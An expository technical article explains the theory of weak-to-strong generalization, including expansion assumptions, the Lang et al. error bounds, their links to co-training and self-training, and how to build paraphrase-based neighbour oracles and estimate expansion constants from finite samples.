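# Testing whether expansion conditions for weak-to-strong generalization hold on real models and data

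## What weak-to-strong bounds assume about neighbouring examples

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model to become more accurate than the weaker source whose labels it learned from. The weaker source, called the teacher, may be a few hand-written rules or a small language model. The stronger model, called the student, usually has a good general representation of text or images from pretraining, and then trains on the teacher's labels instead of correct ones. Engineers use this method because correct labels are expensive and rough ones are nearly free. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who named the effect in 2023, studied it partly because people who supervise a model more capable than themselves are in the position of a weak teacher.

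A powerful enough student could reproduce its teacher's labels, mistakes included. One line of theory explains why the student might instead improve on its teacher by assuming that the data has a property called expansion. Roughly, expansion holds when the examples that the teacher gets wrong lie close to many that it gets right. A student that treats close examples alike then cannot copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting wrong many examples that the teacher got right. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stated this assumption in a form that researchers can in principle check on a finite dataset, and tried to check it.

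### A two-word teacher

Their running example is sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible", labels it negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. (For simplicity, suppose that no review contains both words.) The rule's labels are weak labels, as opposed to the true labels. Reviews with a weak label are covered, and the rest are uncovered. For each true class i (0 for negative, 1 for positive), S_i is the set of covered reviews in that class and T_i is the set of uncovered ones.

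Covered reviews are divided into good examples, whose weak label is right, and bad examples, whose weak label is wrong. A negative review with the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden" is a bad example, because the rule labels it positive. The fraction of bad examples in S_i is α_i, the teacher's error rate on that class. The theory assumes that α_i is strictly between 0 and 1/2.

Two effects need explaining. In pseudolabel correction, the student makes fewer errors than the teacher on covered examples. In coverage expansion, the student does well on uncovered examples, although its training data contained none of them. The name "coverage expansion" is a little confusing, because it refers to an outcome of training, while "expansion" alone refers to an assumption about the data.

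Neither effect is guaranteed. A student whose only input is which words occur in a review can fit the weak labels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then repeats all of the rule's mistakes and is useless on uncovered reviews. Another possible student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning. According to Lang and colleagues, this student improves on the rule over the covered reviews as a whole and does reasonably well on the uncovered ones. Both students are trained on the same reviews and weak labels, so a bound that doesn't depend on the student can't distinguish between them.

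Older theory mostly ignores the student. For this example, with balanced classes and equal error rates α, Lang and colleagues show that a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues comes to 4α(1 − α) on covered examples. At α = 0.2 that is 0.64, more than three times the teacher's own error, and the bound counts every uncovered example as an error. Standard models of noisy labels also fit badly, because they describe a random process that corrupts correct labels, whereas the two-word rule gives the same review the same wrong label every time.

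### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The neighbourhood N(x) of an example x is the set of examples that count as close to x. Any definition of closeness is allowed as long as it is symmetric, meaning that if x' is in N(x), then x is in N(x'). For example, N(x) could be all points within some distance of x in a representation or, if x is a text, all fluent paraphrases of x. For a set U, N(U) is the set of examples that neighbour at least one member of U.

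Robustness is a property of the student. It is defined using r(f, x), the probability that a classifier f assigns different labels to x and a random neighbour of x. The classifier is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η. With η = 0, every neighbour must receive the same label as x, a condition known in the literature as adversarial robustness over the neighbourhood. Below, "robust" means η = 0, and the non-robust share of a group is the fraction of its members at which the student is not robust.

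Expansion relates two groups of examples, A and B. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every subset U of B that makes up more than a fraction q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

On the right stands U's share of its own group, B. On the left stands the share of A that neighbours U. The order of the letters is easy to misread: the sets start in B and reach into A. The threshold q excuses small sets, which may have no neighbours in A at all. In a measurement, the expansion constant c is the smallest ratio of the left-hand share to the right-hand share over all the sets that count. (The strict inequality then becomes an equality for the worst set, which does the proofs no harm.)

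For example, suppose S_0 holds twelve equally likely negative reviews. Eight contain "horrible" and are good (g1 to g8), and four contain "incredible" and are bad (b1 to b4), so the teacher's error rate is 4/12, or 1/3. Let b1 neighbour g1 and g2, b2 neighbour g3 and g4, and b3 neighbour g5 and g6. Review b4 has no good neighbour, and g7 and g8 have no bad neighbour.

For each set of good reviews, the ratio is the share of the bad group it reaches divided by the share of the good group it contains. The set {g1, g2} is a quarter of the good group and reaches b1, a quarter of the bad group, so its ratio is 1. The set {g7, g8} reaches nothing, so its ratio is 0, and c is also 0 for any q below 0.25. At q = 0.25, only sets of three or more reviews count, which excludes {g7, g8}. Of the 219 remaining sets, {g1, g2, g7, g8} has the lowest ratio. It is half of the good group but reaches only a quarter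 of the bad group, so c = 0.5.

### Only sets that a student can produce

The set {g1, g2, g7, g8} matters only if some student could single it out, because the proofs below apply expansion only to the examples on which a particular trained classifier is robust and right, or robust and wrong. Lang and colleagues therefore require expansion only for two families of sets, each with one set per classifier in the student class. The robust mistakes are the sets of examples on which the classifier is robust and gives the wrong label. The robust non-mistakes are the sets on which it is robust and gives the right label.

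In the twelve-review case, suppose the class contains three classifiers. The first is robust and right on all eight good reviews, the second on g1 to g6, and the third on all but g1. Their ratios are 0.75, 1 and about 0.86, respectively. The constant rises from 0.5 to 0.75, with the same data and neighbours.

This restriction makes a test possible. Checking every subset exactly is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for such problems. Allowing arbitrary sets also creates a statistical problem, because someone can always pick out the sampled points that happen to lack neighbours, and no sample size settles whether those points also lack neighbours in the full distribution. The mistake sets of a class of classifiers are less flexible. For two-label problems, Lang and colleagues prove that the family of these sets (before the cut to robust points) has a VC dimension no larger than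 that of the student class. VC dimension measures how many different patterns of labels a class can produce, and when it is modest, what holds on a large sample roughly holds for the whole distribution. It remains open whether anyone can find the worst set in such a family efficiently.

The restriction makes the constant c depend on the neighbourhood and the student class as well as the data, so a value measured with one representation may not carry over to another. The test also needs true labels to identify a classifier's mistakes, although a weak teacher is meant to make those labels unnecessary. Finally, a sample rarely contains two reviews that paraphrase each other, so the measurement relies on a neighbourhood oracle, a procedure that takes an example from one group and returns one of its neighbours in another.

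### The bound for covered examples

Write w_i for the weak error, the share of S_i on which the student f disagrees with the weak label. Write ρ(S_i) for the non-robust share of S_i, and err(f, y | S_i) for the share on which the student gets the true label y wrong. Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues has two conditions:

- The robust non-mistakes among the good examples of S_i expand into the bad examples of S_i, with threshold q and some constant c > 0.
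- The student disagrees with the weak label, or is not robust, on at most a fraction 1 − q − α_i of S_i.

Under these conditions,

err(f, y | S_i) ≤ [w_i − α_i(2c′ − 1) + 2c′α_i ρ(S_i)] / (1 − 2c′α_i), where c′ = c / (1 − α_i + cα_i).

The paper's theorem also covers students that are η-robust for η above 0, but requires a stricter condition for them, robust expansion. The plain version is the case η = 0.

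The key step of the proof starts from a good example on which the student is right and robust. Because the student is robust there, it gives the example and a bad neighbour the same label. Both lie in S_i, so they also have the same true label, and the student is therefore right on the bad neighbour, where the teacher was wrong. By expansion, if the student is right and robust on a share v of the good examples, it is right on at least a share cv of the bad ones.

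The rest is bookkeeping, and with two labels it fits in a few lines. Let p be the student's true error on S_i and k the share of bad examples that it gets right. The student disagrees with the teacher on the good examples that it gets wrong and on the bad examples that it gets right. Its true errors are the good examples that it gets wrong and the bad examples that it leaves wrong. Comparing the two totals gives

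p = w_i + α_i − 2α_i k.

If the student corrected nothing, k would be 0 and its error would be w_i + α_i, which is also what the triangle inequality gives without any assumption on the data. The key step is a lower bound on k. For a student that is robust everywhere, the bound is k ≥ c′(1 − p), where c′ is c restated for the whole of S_i instead of its good part. Substituting this bound and solving for p gives the theorem with ρ(S_i) = 0.

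The second condition of the theorem is there to make sure that the set in question is large enough to expand. Good examples make up 1 − α_i of S_i. Take away at most 1 − q − α_i, and at least q of S_i consists of good examples on which the student is right and robust. As a share of the good examples alone that is at least q/(1 − α_i), which is more than q whenever q is above 0. (The published proof multiplies by 1 − α_i at this point where it should divide, but its conclusion survives the correction.)

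Of the twelve reviews, suppose the student is right and robust on all eight good ones, which means it must also be right on b1, b2 and b3, but it copies the teacher's mistake on b4. Its weak error is 3/12 and its true error is 1/12, or 0.083, compared with 1/3 for the teacher. With c = 0.75, the theorem gives a bound of exactly 1/12. With c = 0.5, the value for arbitrary subsets, the bound rises to 0.31, barely below the teacher's error. The first bound matches the true error exactly largely because the example is so tidy, but the gap between the two bounds shows how much can depend on which sets have to expand.

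For a student that is robust everywhere, the bound is informative, meaning lower than the teacher's error rate, exactly when w_i < 2c′α_i(1 − α_i). So the student has to fit the weak labels fairly well. It cannot fit them perfectly, because when c is above 0, a fully robust student that meets the theorem's conditions gets some bad examples right, and each of those is a disagreement with the teacher. This argument does not apply to the word-counting student, which is not robust because its label flips when a paraphrase swaps "incredible" for "horrible".

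### The bound for uncovered examples

For uncovered examples the student has no weak labels to agree or disagree with, so the argument has to run through their covered neighbours. Theorem B.2 uses two expansion constants with a common threshold q. The constant c₁ describes how the student class's robust mistakes on T_i expand into the good examples of S_i. The constant c₂ describes how its robust non-mistakes on T_i expand into the bad examples. The student must satisfy

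w_i + ρ(T_i) < c₁(1 − q − α_i),

where ρ(T_i) is the non-robust share of T_i. Then, with c_min and c_max for the smaller and larger of the two constants,

err(f, y | T_i) ≤ [1 + α_i / (c_min/c_max − 2α_i)] · ρ(T_i) + max{ q, (w_i − c₂α_i) / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α_i) }.

Suppose the student is robust and wrong on some uncovered review. It is then wrong on that review's good neighbours as well, and since their weak labels are right, it disagrees with the teacher there. Now suppose it is robust and right on an uncovered review. It is then right on the bad neighbours, whose weak labels are wrong, and again it disagrees with the teacher. Mistakes and correct answers on uncovered reviews both leave a trace in the weak error. If u and v are the shares of T_i on which the student is robustly wrong and robustly right,

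w_i ≥ c₁(1 − α_i)u + c₂α_i v.

For a student that is robust everywhere, v = 1 − u, and solving for u gives the long fraction in the bound. The q appears beside it because a set of mistakes no larger than q need not expand, so it could go undetected.

Assuming that uncovered examples have badly labelled neighbours tightens the bound in Theorem B.2, because the constant c₂ sets a baseline for disagreement. Even a perfect student would disagree with the teacher on about c₂α_i of S_i, so the theorem subtracts that amount and counts only the remaining disagreement as mistakes. Lang and colleagues also prove a looser bound that uses only expansion into the good examples. For a fully robust student, it is the larger of q and w_i/(c(1 − α_i)). With α_i = 0.2, a weak error w_i of 0.25, all constants equal to 1 and a negligible q, the looser bound is 0.31 and Theorem B.2 gives 0.08.

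Because of its denominators, this formula makes sense only under two conditions, which the theorem as printed does not list. The long fraction requires c₁(1 − α_i) > c₂α_i, and the factor on the non-robust share requires c_min/c_max > 2α_i. Both hold when the two constants are equal, because α_i is below 1/2. Either can fail when the constants are far apart, so anyone using measured values should check them.

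### From two views to neighbours

The assumption goes back to co-training, a method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) considers web pages, which have two "views", the words on the page and the words in links to it. A classifier that uses one view labels pages to train a classifier that uses only the other. For example, if "my advisor" in a link suggests a faculty home page, pages with such links become probable positive examples for the page-text classifier. The paper's guarantee assumes that the two views are independent given the true label. If they are, and the target can be learned from randomly corrupted labels, unlabelled data can be used to improve any weakly useful predictor to arbitrarily high accuracy.

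In the newer terms, two pages are neighbours if they share the view that the student sees. The student cannot tell such neighbours apart, so it is robust everywhere, and conditional independence gives c = 1 and q = 0. Lang and colleagues show that both of their bounds then reduce to (w_i − α_i)/(1 − 2α_i), the formula they trace to Blum and Mitchell. This is the strongest form of expansion, and real data is very unlikely to have it. Blum and Mitchell had doubts too, remarking that under independence only four labellings fit the data: the true one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. Unlabelled pages alone would then almost determine the correct labels.

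In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced the assumption that the two views are independent with a much weaker condition. The probability that exactly one view's classifier is confident about an example must be at least ε times the probability that both are confident or the probability that neither is, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, one classifier can seldom label examples that the other is unsure about. They gave the example of clustered data in which each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other. The views are then far from independent, but confidence can still spread from cluster to cluster until it covers the class. They also defined a version of the condition restricted to sets from a hypothesis class, and noted in a footnote that a few non-expanding sets might do no harm if co-training is unlikely to encounter them. Their proofs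 require classifiers that are never "confident but wrong", so they do not allow for bad examples.

Bad examples are central in self-training, where a model learns from an earlier model's predictions. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022, revised from 2020) drops the two views and builds neighbourhoods from data augmentation, which makes small alterations to an image that should not change its class. Two images are neighbours if some point lies within a small distance of an augmented version of each. Expansion means that every sufficiently small set within a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as probable as the set, with c above 1. Because c compares a set with its own neighbourhood inside one class, it is not on the same scale as the constants in Theorems B.1 and B.2. Wei and colleagues also assume that few pairs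 of neighbours belong to different classes. Such pairs weaken the bounds in the later theorems by increasing the non-robust share, since a student that labels both images correctly is not robust at either.

The self-training result is of little direct use for a two-word rule. Lang and colleagues adapted it by counting abstentions as teacher errors, and found that it then requires the teacher to cover at least two-thirds of the data. The self-training result's version for covered examples also assumes expansion in the opposite direction from Theorem B.1. The student's robust mistakes on bad examples must expand into the good ones with a constant above α_i/(1 − α_i), whereas Theorem B.1 requires only a constant above 0. Wei and colleagues did establish that expansion is a claim about the whole population of possible examples, which affects every later attempt to measure it, because the examples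 in a training set lie too far apart for their neighbourhoods to overlap.

### What to measure

Putting numbers into Theorems B.1 and B.2 takes five kinds of quantity, separately for each true class i:

- **α_i**, the teacher's error rate on covered examples. This needs true labels for a sample of S_i.
- **w_i**, the weak error. It takes the student's predictions and the weak labels on S_i, with true labels only to sort the examples by class.
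- **c**, the expansion constant, in three versions: from good to bad examples for Theorem B.1, and from uncovered to good (c₁) and uncovered to bad (c₂) for Theorem B.2. All three need neighbours and true labels.
- **q**, the size below which sets need not expand. The experimenter chooses it: a larger q can raise c by excusing awkward sets, but it tightens the conditions on the student and puts a floor under the bound for uncovered examples.
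- **ρ(S_i) and ρ(T_i)**, the non-robust shares. These need neighbours and the student's predictions on them, and no true labels beyond those that sort examples by class.

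## Choosing neighbours and generating neighbour pairs

Two of these five quantities, the expansion constant and the non-robust shares, are undefined until the experimenter decides which examples count as neighbours. The theorems accept any symmetric definition, but most would be useless. A useful one links examples that the teacher treats differently, because otherwise c is 0. It also does not link examples with different true labels, because no student can be both right and robust on such a pair.

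### Balls, paraphrases and augmentations

One option is a ball in a representation, where two examples are neighbours if their vectors lie within a distance r of each other. This definition is symmetric, works for any data that a network can turn into vectors, and makes it easy to check whether two examples are neighbours. Robustness is also easy to check if the student is a linear classifier on the same representation, because it is certain to be robust at every example more than r from its decision boundary. The weakness is that examples with different meanings can be close together. For example, a representation may place a review that praises a film's ending near one that complains about it, because they share most of their subject matter. It is also hard to turn an arbitrary vector inside the ball back into a review.

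For text, the neighbours of a review can instead be its fluent paraphrases. A real paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, and therefore the sentiment. The two-word teacher depends only on the words, so its label can change between a review and its paraphrase. People can also judge a pair by reading it. However, nobody can list all the paraphrases of a review, so the experimenter depends on a model to generate some of them.

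For images, augmentation takes the place of paraphrase. Wei and colleagues compare augmented versions of both images, which keeps their definition symmetric even when an augmentation, such as cropping, can't be undone. Engineers usually know which augmentations preserve the class, and they can enlarge neighbourhoods by augmenting more strongly. Wei and colleagues note that this raises the expansion constant, and they suggest it as one reason why aggressive augmentation improved representation learning in earlier experiments. Only experiments can show whether an augmented photograph comes close to one that the teacher labels differently.

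### The cost of a wider neighbourhood

Widening the neighbourhoods adds neighbours without removing any, so the expansion ratio of a fixed set rises or stays the same. Robustness falls or stays the same, because each new neighbour is another example the student might label differently.

Suppose the ten reviews in S_0 lie on a line. The teacher labels the reviews at positions 1 to 8 correctly (the good ones) and those at 10 and 11 incorrectly (the bad ones), so its error rate is 0.2. The nearest positive review is at 14. Two reviews are neighbours if they are at most r apart. The student is right about every review, so its true error is 0 and its weak error, measured against the teacher's labels, is 0.2. To keep c simple, let the student class contain only this student, and let q be small.

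| r | Good reviews where the student is robust | Bad reviews they reach | c | Non-robust share of S_0 | Bound from Theorem B.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.14 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.60 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

With r = 2 the neighbourhoods are too narrow, and the bound is worse than the teacher's error rate. At r = 3 both bad reviews have good neighbours, and the bound is at its best. Larger radii reach no more bad reviews. The constant keeps rising only because the set of robust good reviews shrinks, and the growing non-robust share worsens the bound by more than the larger constant improves it. An experimenter who tries several radii should therefore compare the bounds rather than the constants, then repeat the measurement at the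 chosen radius on fresh data.

The constant of a whole student class can also fall as neighbourhoods widen, if the student loses robustness at the good examples that have bad neighbours. In the extreme case, a student that copies the teacher is right on every good example and wrong on every bad one, so it is not robust at any good example with a bad neighbour. The remaining robust good examples have no bad neighbours, so c is 0. From this, Lang and colleagues conclude that the expansion condition fails whenever the class contains a perfect copy of the teacher. Their proof omits the case in which the remaining examples make up no more than the threshold q and the condition therefore does not require them to expand. In that case, the copying student violates the theorem's other condition, the limit on disagreement and non-robustness, so the bound still does not apply to it.

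### Why a sample may contain no neighbours

Wei and colleagues give an example that shows how much less a sample can expand than its population. Each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction, and two points are neighbours if they lie within 1/√d of each other. If a plane through the centre cuts the cloud in half, the neighbourhood of one half extends one standard deviation past the plane and covers 84% of the class, about 1.7 times the original half. Every set containing at most half of the class grows by a factor of at least 1.5.

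However, two points drawn at random from that class lie about √2 apart, which in 1,000 dimensions is about 45 times the maximum distance between neighbours. No sample of realistic size would contain a neighbouring pair, so a researcher who looked only at the sampled points would measure zero expansion even though the population expands well.

### The oracle and its inequality

The neighbourhood oracle gets round this by generating the missing neighbour, n(x), in group B for each example x in group A. For Theorem B.1, the oracle takes a bad review and returns a good one. The sets that have to expand consist of good reviews, and the experimenter needs to estimate the share of bad reviews that neighbour such a set U. To do this, the experimenter samples bad reviews and checks whether each has a neighbour in U.

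With an oracle, the check is simply whether n(x) lies in U. Lang and colleagues show that

P(N(U) | A) ≥ P(n(x) ∈ U | A).

If n(x) is in U, then x has a neighbour in U and so belongs to N(U). The reverse can fail, because the oracle may return a neighbour outside U when x has others inside it. A valid oracle can therefore miss connections but not add false ones, so the expansion it gives for any particular set is at most the true value. This argument requires each output to be a possible member of B and a neighbour of the example it came from, but the outputs don't have to be distributed like real members of B.

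The loss can be large. Among the twelve reviews described earlier, b1 is a neighbour of both g1 and g2, and one of the three classifiers is robust and right on every good review except g1. Suppose the oracle returns g1 for b1, g3 for b2, g5 for b3, and nothing for b4, which has no good neighbour. The oracle then misses the link from b1 to g2, and that classifier's ratio drops from 0.86 to 0.57. This is the lowest of the three ratios, so the measured constant is 0.57 instead of 0.75, and the bound for the student in that example rises from 0.083 to 0.25. If the oracle had returned g2 for b1, there would have been no loss.

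Real oracles also return nothing for some examples that have neighbours. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a language model refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because of explicit language. Reviews of violent films could cause similar refusals. Counting each failure as a miss preserves the inequality, but dropping failures from the sample does not, because the remaining examples are the ones that were easiest to connect.

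The guarantee holds for one given set at a time. The constant c is a minimum over many sets, so the estimate of c can still be too high if the estimator misses the worst one.

### An oracle for film reviews

Lang and colleagues built their oracle for the two-word teacher from a paraphrase model, GPT-4 and a classifier trained on true labels. The following invented review is a bad example because it is negative but the teacher labels it positive: "The plot makes no sense. The final chase goes on for an incredible length of time, and I kept checking my watch."

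1. The paraphrase model rewrites the review without using either trigger word. To enforce this, the experimenter sets the model's scores for "incredible" and "horrible" to minus infinity at every step, so that it can never choose them. The result might be: "The story is incoherent. The last chase drags on so long that I kept looking at my watch." The teacher abstains on this text, which makes it an uncovered neighbour.
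2. The classifier trained on true labels checks the rewrite. If it predicts "positive", the experimenter discards the text and samples another.
3. GPT-4 receives one randomly chosen sentence of the new text, with instructions to paraphrase it and include "horrible", the word that matches the true label. The second sentence might become: "The last chase drags on for a horrible length of time, and I kept looking at my watch." Sampling continues until the required word appears.
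4. The classifier checks the label again. The finished review contains "horrible" and not "incredible", so the teacher labels it correctly, and it is a good example.

The original review and the text from step 1 form a bad–uncovered pair, which is required for the constant c₂. The original review and the finished review form a bad–good pair for Theorem B.1. For c₁, the procedure starts from a good review and ends after step 2.

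Lang and colleagues define the neighbours of a review as the texts that the paraphrase model can produce from it. However, the finished review is a rewrite of a rewrite and comes from a different model, so it is a neighbour of the original only under a wider definition that allows both models and both steps. That definition is reasonable, but anyone measuring the student's robustness has to use it too.

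### Rewrites that change the true label

If a rewrite changes the true label, the pair is invalid and the measured constant can be too high. For example, "The twist was incredible, and I mean that literally" is a complaint. Without the trigger word it might become "I could not believe the twist", which sounds like praise. The classifier is supposed to catch these label changes, but it misclassifies 10.6% of ordinary test reviews. The inserted word also always agrees with the label that the classifier is checking for, so a classifier that relies heavily on single words will accept such rewrites too easily.

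People can detect this failure by reading a sample of the pairs. Recent evidence suggests that unconstrained paraphrases would do fairly well on this check. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of decision-making by language models, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts, and 262 of the rewrites passed two judges. The authors inspected 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. However, zero failures in 50 is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, and the meaning of a prompt with a fixed structure is easier to preserve than the tone of a sarcastic review.

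Constraints make the task harder. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis, reports that ChatGPT often made additional or different changes when asked for one specific type of change. The models were older, but an instruction to insert "horrible" and leave everything else alone is a similar request.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite short film reviews to reverse their sentiment, then asked people and other models to label the results. They tested ten combinations of model and method, with 45 reviews in each. People judged that the label had flipped in 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the combination, while the judge models reported 62% to 98%. In nine of the ten combinations, every judge model reported more flips than people did. The judge models probably respond to inserted sentiment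 words even when the rest of the sentence has not changed to match, which is the error to worry about in the oracle's filter.

Across three datasets, independent models with no training on the dataset came closest to people's judgments, and fine-tuned judges did worst. The film-review results didn't follow this pattern, since a fine-tuned judge came closest, or tied for closest, in five of the ten combinations. The overall pattern therefore may not count against a filter trained on film reviews. People also agreed with one another only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), so even a hand check leaves some doubt about individual pairs.

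### Text that no reviewer would write

A rewrite can keep the label and still sound unnatural. *Say It Another Way* (2025) describes a model that replaced "stayed behind" with "lingered behind" and "calm" with "pacify". One annotator rejected the paraphrase as unrealistic and another accepted it. An experimenter can ask readers to judge the rewrites, or train a classifier to distinguish real reviews from generated ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the two kinds of text differ.

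Odd text does not invalidate the inequality for a strictly robust student. A student that is right on the generated review and robust there is also right on the original, however unlikely anyone was to write the generated one. But the experimenter has to test robustness at the generated review itself, and a student that is robust at most real reviews may not be robust at an odd one. Odd text is a bigger problem for the version of the theory that covers students that are only η-robust. That version requires robust expansion, which weights each link by the probabilities of both examples, so links through text that nobody would write count for almost nothing.

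### Links that run in one direction

Lang and colleagues' argument requires x to be a neighbour of n(x), but generating n(x) from x only shows that n(x) can come from x. Human and machine prose differ enough for this to matter. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase human-written sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous output. At each step they also measured how probable the earlier text was as a paraphrase of the later one. This probability was low at first, so the models could not easily have recovered the human original from its paraphrase. After more rounds the two directions became about equally easy, because the outputs had begun alternating between two similar forms. Switching between prompts or models did not stop this alternation.

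We can make the definition symmetric by calling two texts neighbours if either could be generated from the other. But if an experimenter tests the student's robustness at a generated review by sampling paraphrases of it, the sample will almost never include the human original, and the proof depends on that pair. The experimenter should therefore also compare the student's labels on the original and the generated review directly.

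A generator that favours a few forms also makes expansion look lower, because the oracle misses neighbours phrased in other ways, and robustness look higher, because the student is never tested on those phrasings.

### Teachers without trigger words

The construction for film reviews works because anyone can see what determines the teacher's label. When the teacher is a neural network, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, there is no word to block or insert. The experimenter can instead generate paraphrases of a bad example, run the teacher on each, and keep one that the teacher labels correctly. But ordinary paraphrases may seldom change the teacher's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested seven language models on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in the original wording and in paraphrase. The shares of correct answers, wrong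 answers and abstentions, which correspond to good, bad and uncovered examples, moved by at most 3.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for instance, went from 76.3% correct to 73.7%. These are net changes between the original answer and a majority vote over the paraphrases, so they may hide many individual flips that cancel out. If flips are rare, the oracle will return no neighbour for many bad examples, and the measured constant will be low even where suitable neighbours exist.

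A more forceful method is to search for a rewrite that changes the teacher's label. *iFlip* (2026) does this by revising a text repeatedly, and scores the results on how often the model's label flips, how similar the two texts are and how fluent the new one is. None of these scores measures whether the true label stays the same, so an oracle built this way would need a separate check for that.

That check matters more when the search goes from a good example to a bad one than when it goes the other way. Theorem B.1 requires a path from a bad example to a good one, so the search ends when the teacher gives the label that was correct for the original. A teacher that is right more often than not gives that label mostly to texts for which it is correct. The adapted self-training result of Wei and colleagues requires a path from a good example to a bad one, so the search ends when the teacher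 gives a label that was wrong for the original, and the easiest way to get one is to change what the review means.

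## Estimating the expansion constant from a finite sample

With a neighbourhood oracle, an experimenter can estimate expansion by counting. For Theorem B.1, this takes a sample of bad reviews, a sample of good reviews from the same true class, and an oracle n that rewrites each bad review as a good one. For any set U of good reviews, the estimated ratio is

ĉ(U) = (share of sampled bad reviews x with n(x) in U) / (share of sampled good reviews in U).

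### The ratio for one student

Each set that matters to Theorem B.1 consists of the good reviews (those the teacher got right) on which some student is robust and right. If we ignore robustness, the ratio is the student's accuracy on rewritten versions of the teacher's mistakes divided by its accuracy on the good reviews. For example, a student that correctly classifies 40 of 50 rewrites and 190 of 200 good reviews has a ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. The calculation doesn't use the student's answers on the 50 original reviews that the teacher got wrong.

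The two constants in Theorem B.2 have similar translations. Here the oracle's rewrites contain no trigger word, so they are uncovered.

| Constant | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| c | Accuracy on good rewrites of bad examples | Accuracy on good examples |
| c₁ | Error rate on uncovered rewrites of good examples | Error rate on uncovered examples |
| c₂ | Accuracy on uncovered rewrites of bad examples | Accuracy on uncovered examples |

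The constant c₁ improves when the student makes more mistakes on the rewrites, because Theorem B.2 uses the good neighbours of uncovered reviews to detect mistakes on those reviews. If a student is wrong on 15% of uncovered reviews but only 3% of the rewrites, c₁ is 0.2, and most of the student's mistakes could go undetected. This could easily happen with film reviews. People who write "horrible" tend to be emphatic, so a rewrite without that word is probably still easier to classify than an average review.

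Ignoring robustness can also make the ratio meaningless. For example, the word-counting student copies the two-word teacher. Every good rewrite of a bad negative review contains "horrible", so the student classifies all the rewrites correctly, and it also classifies all the good reviews correctly. Its ratio is 1 and its weak error is 0. If the teacher's error rate is 0.105, Theorem B.1 without its robustness term gives an error bound of −0.13, even though the student has corrected none of the teacher's mistakes. With robustness included, the numerator falls to 0, as it does for any exact copy of the teacher.

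### From one student to a class

The expansion constant is the smallest of these ratios over the student class, counting only sets larger than the threshold q. Since the sample gives only approximate shares, Lang and colleagues include every set whose sample share is at least q − ε, for some small ε.

Bounding the error of one trained student does not require this minimum. The proof of Theorem B.1 applies expansion only to that student's own set, so that set's ratio on fresh data is enough. But the fresh data must have true labels, and with those the experimenter could count the student's errors directly. The minimum is useful for the more general claim that the data and the student class together produce correction whichever student training returns. Explaining weak-to-strong generalization requires a claim of this kind. Lang and colleagues accordingly describe their test as a source of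 evidence for the assumptions, and not, at present, as part of a training method.

### A guarantee for every set at once

An estimate for one set may be too high by chance, and an experimenter who examines many sets will probably find some that are. Theorem D.1 of Lang and colleagues limits the largest overestimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set U in the family satisfies

ĉ(U) − c(U) ≤ 4(4 + √γ) · √( [V log(2em/V) + log(8/δ)] / (n_A q̄²) ).

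Here c(U) is the ratio that the same oracle would give on the whole population. The other symbols are as follows:

- **n_A** is the number of sampled bad reviews. Generating ten rewrites of each does not increase it, because rewrites of the same review are not independent.
- **q̄** is a lower limit on the true share of the good reviews in any set in the family. It appears because dividing by a small share magnifies errors.
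- **V** is the VC dimension of the family of sets, and **m** is the total number of sampled reviews, good and bad. The term V log(2em/V) is the price of covering every set at once.
- **γ** is n_B q̄/n_A, where n_B is the number of sampled good reviews. It compares the number of good reviews expected in a set of the minimum size with the number of bad reviews.
- **δ** is the permitted probability of failure. It matters little, because it appears only inside a logarithm.

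For a single set, the proof uses one standard inequality to show that the denominator is unlikely to be much too small, and another to show that the numerator is unlikely to be much too large. To extend this to the whole family, the proof introduces a second sample of the same size. If some set has a much higher ratio in the first sample than in the population, it will probably also have a higher ratio in the first sample than in the second. That comparison depends only on the 2m reviews in the two samples, which a family with VC dimension V can divide in at most (2em/V)^V ways. The proof adds up the failure probabilities for all these divisions, so the logarithm of their number appears in the result.

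The formula above, taken from the preprint, is missing a factor of γ. The factor appears next to n_A in the last inequality of the proof, but the theorem's statement omits it. As stated, the guarantee gets worse when good reviews are added, because they increase γ, although more data should help. Restoring the factor divides the margin by √γ.

### Robust sets can be more complicated

The theorem requires a value for V. For plain mistake sets with two labels, we can use the VC dimension of the student class, by the result mentioned earlier (Proposition D.1 of Lang and colleagues). This works because, once the true labels are fixed, knowing which examples a student gets wrong is the same as knowing how it labels them.

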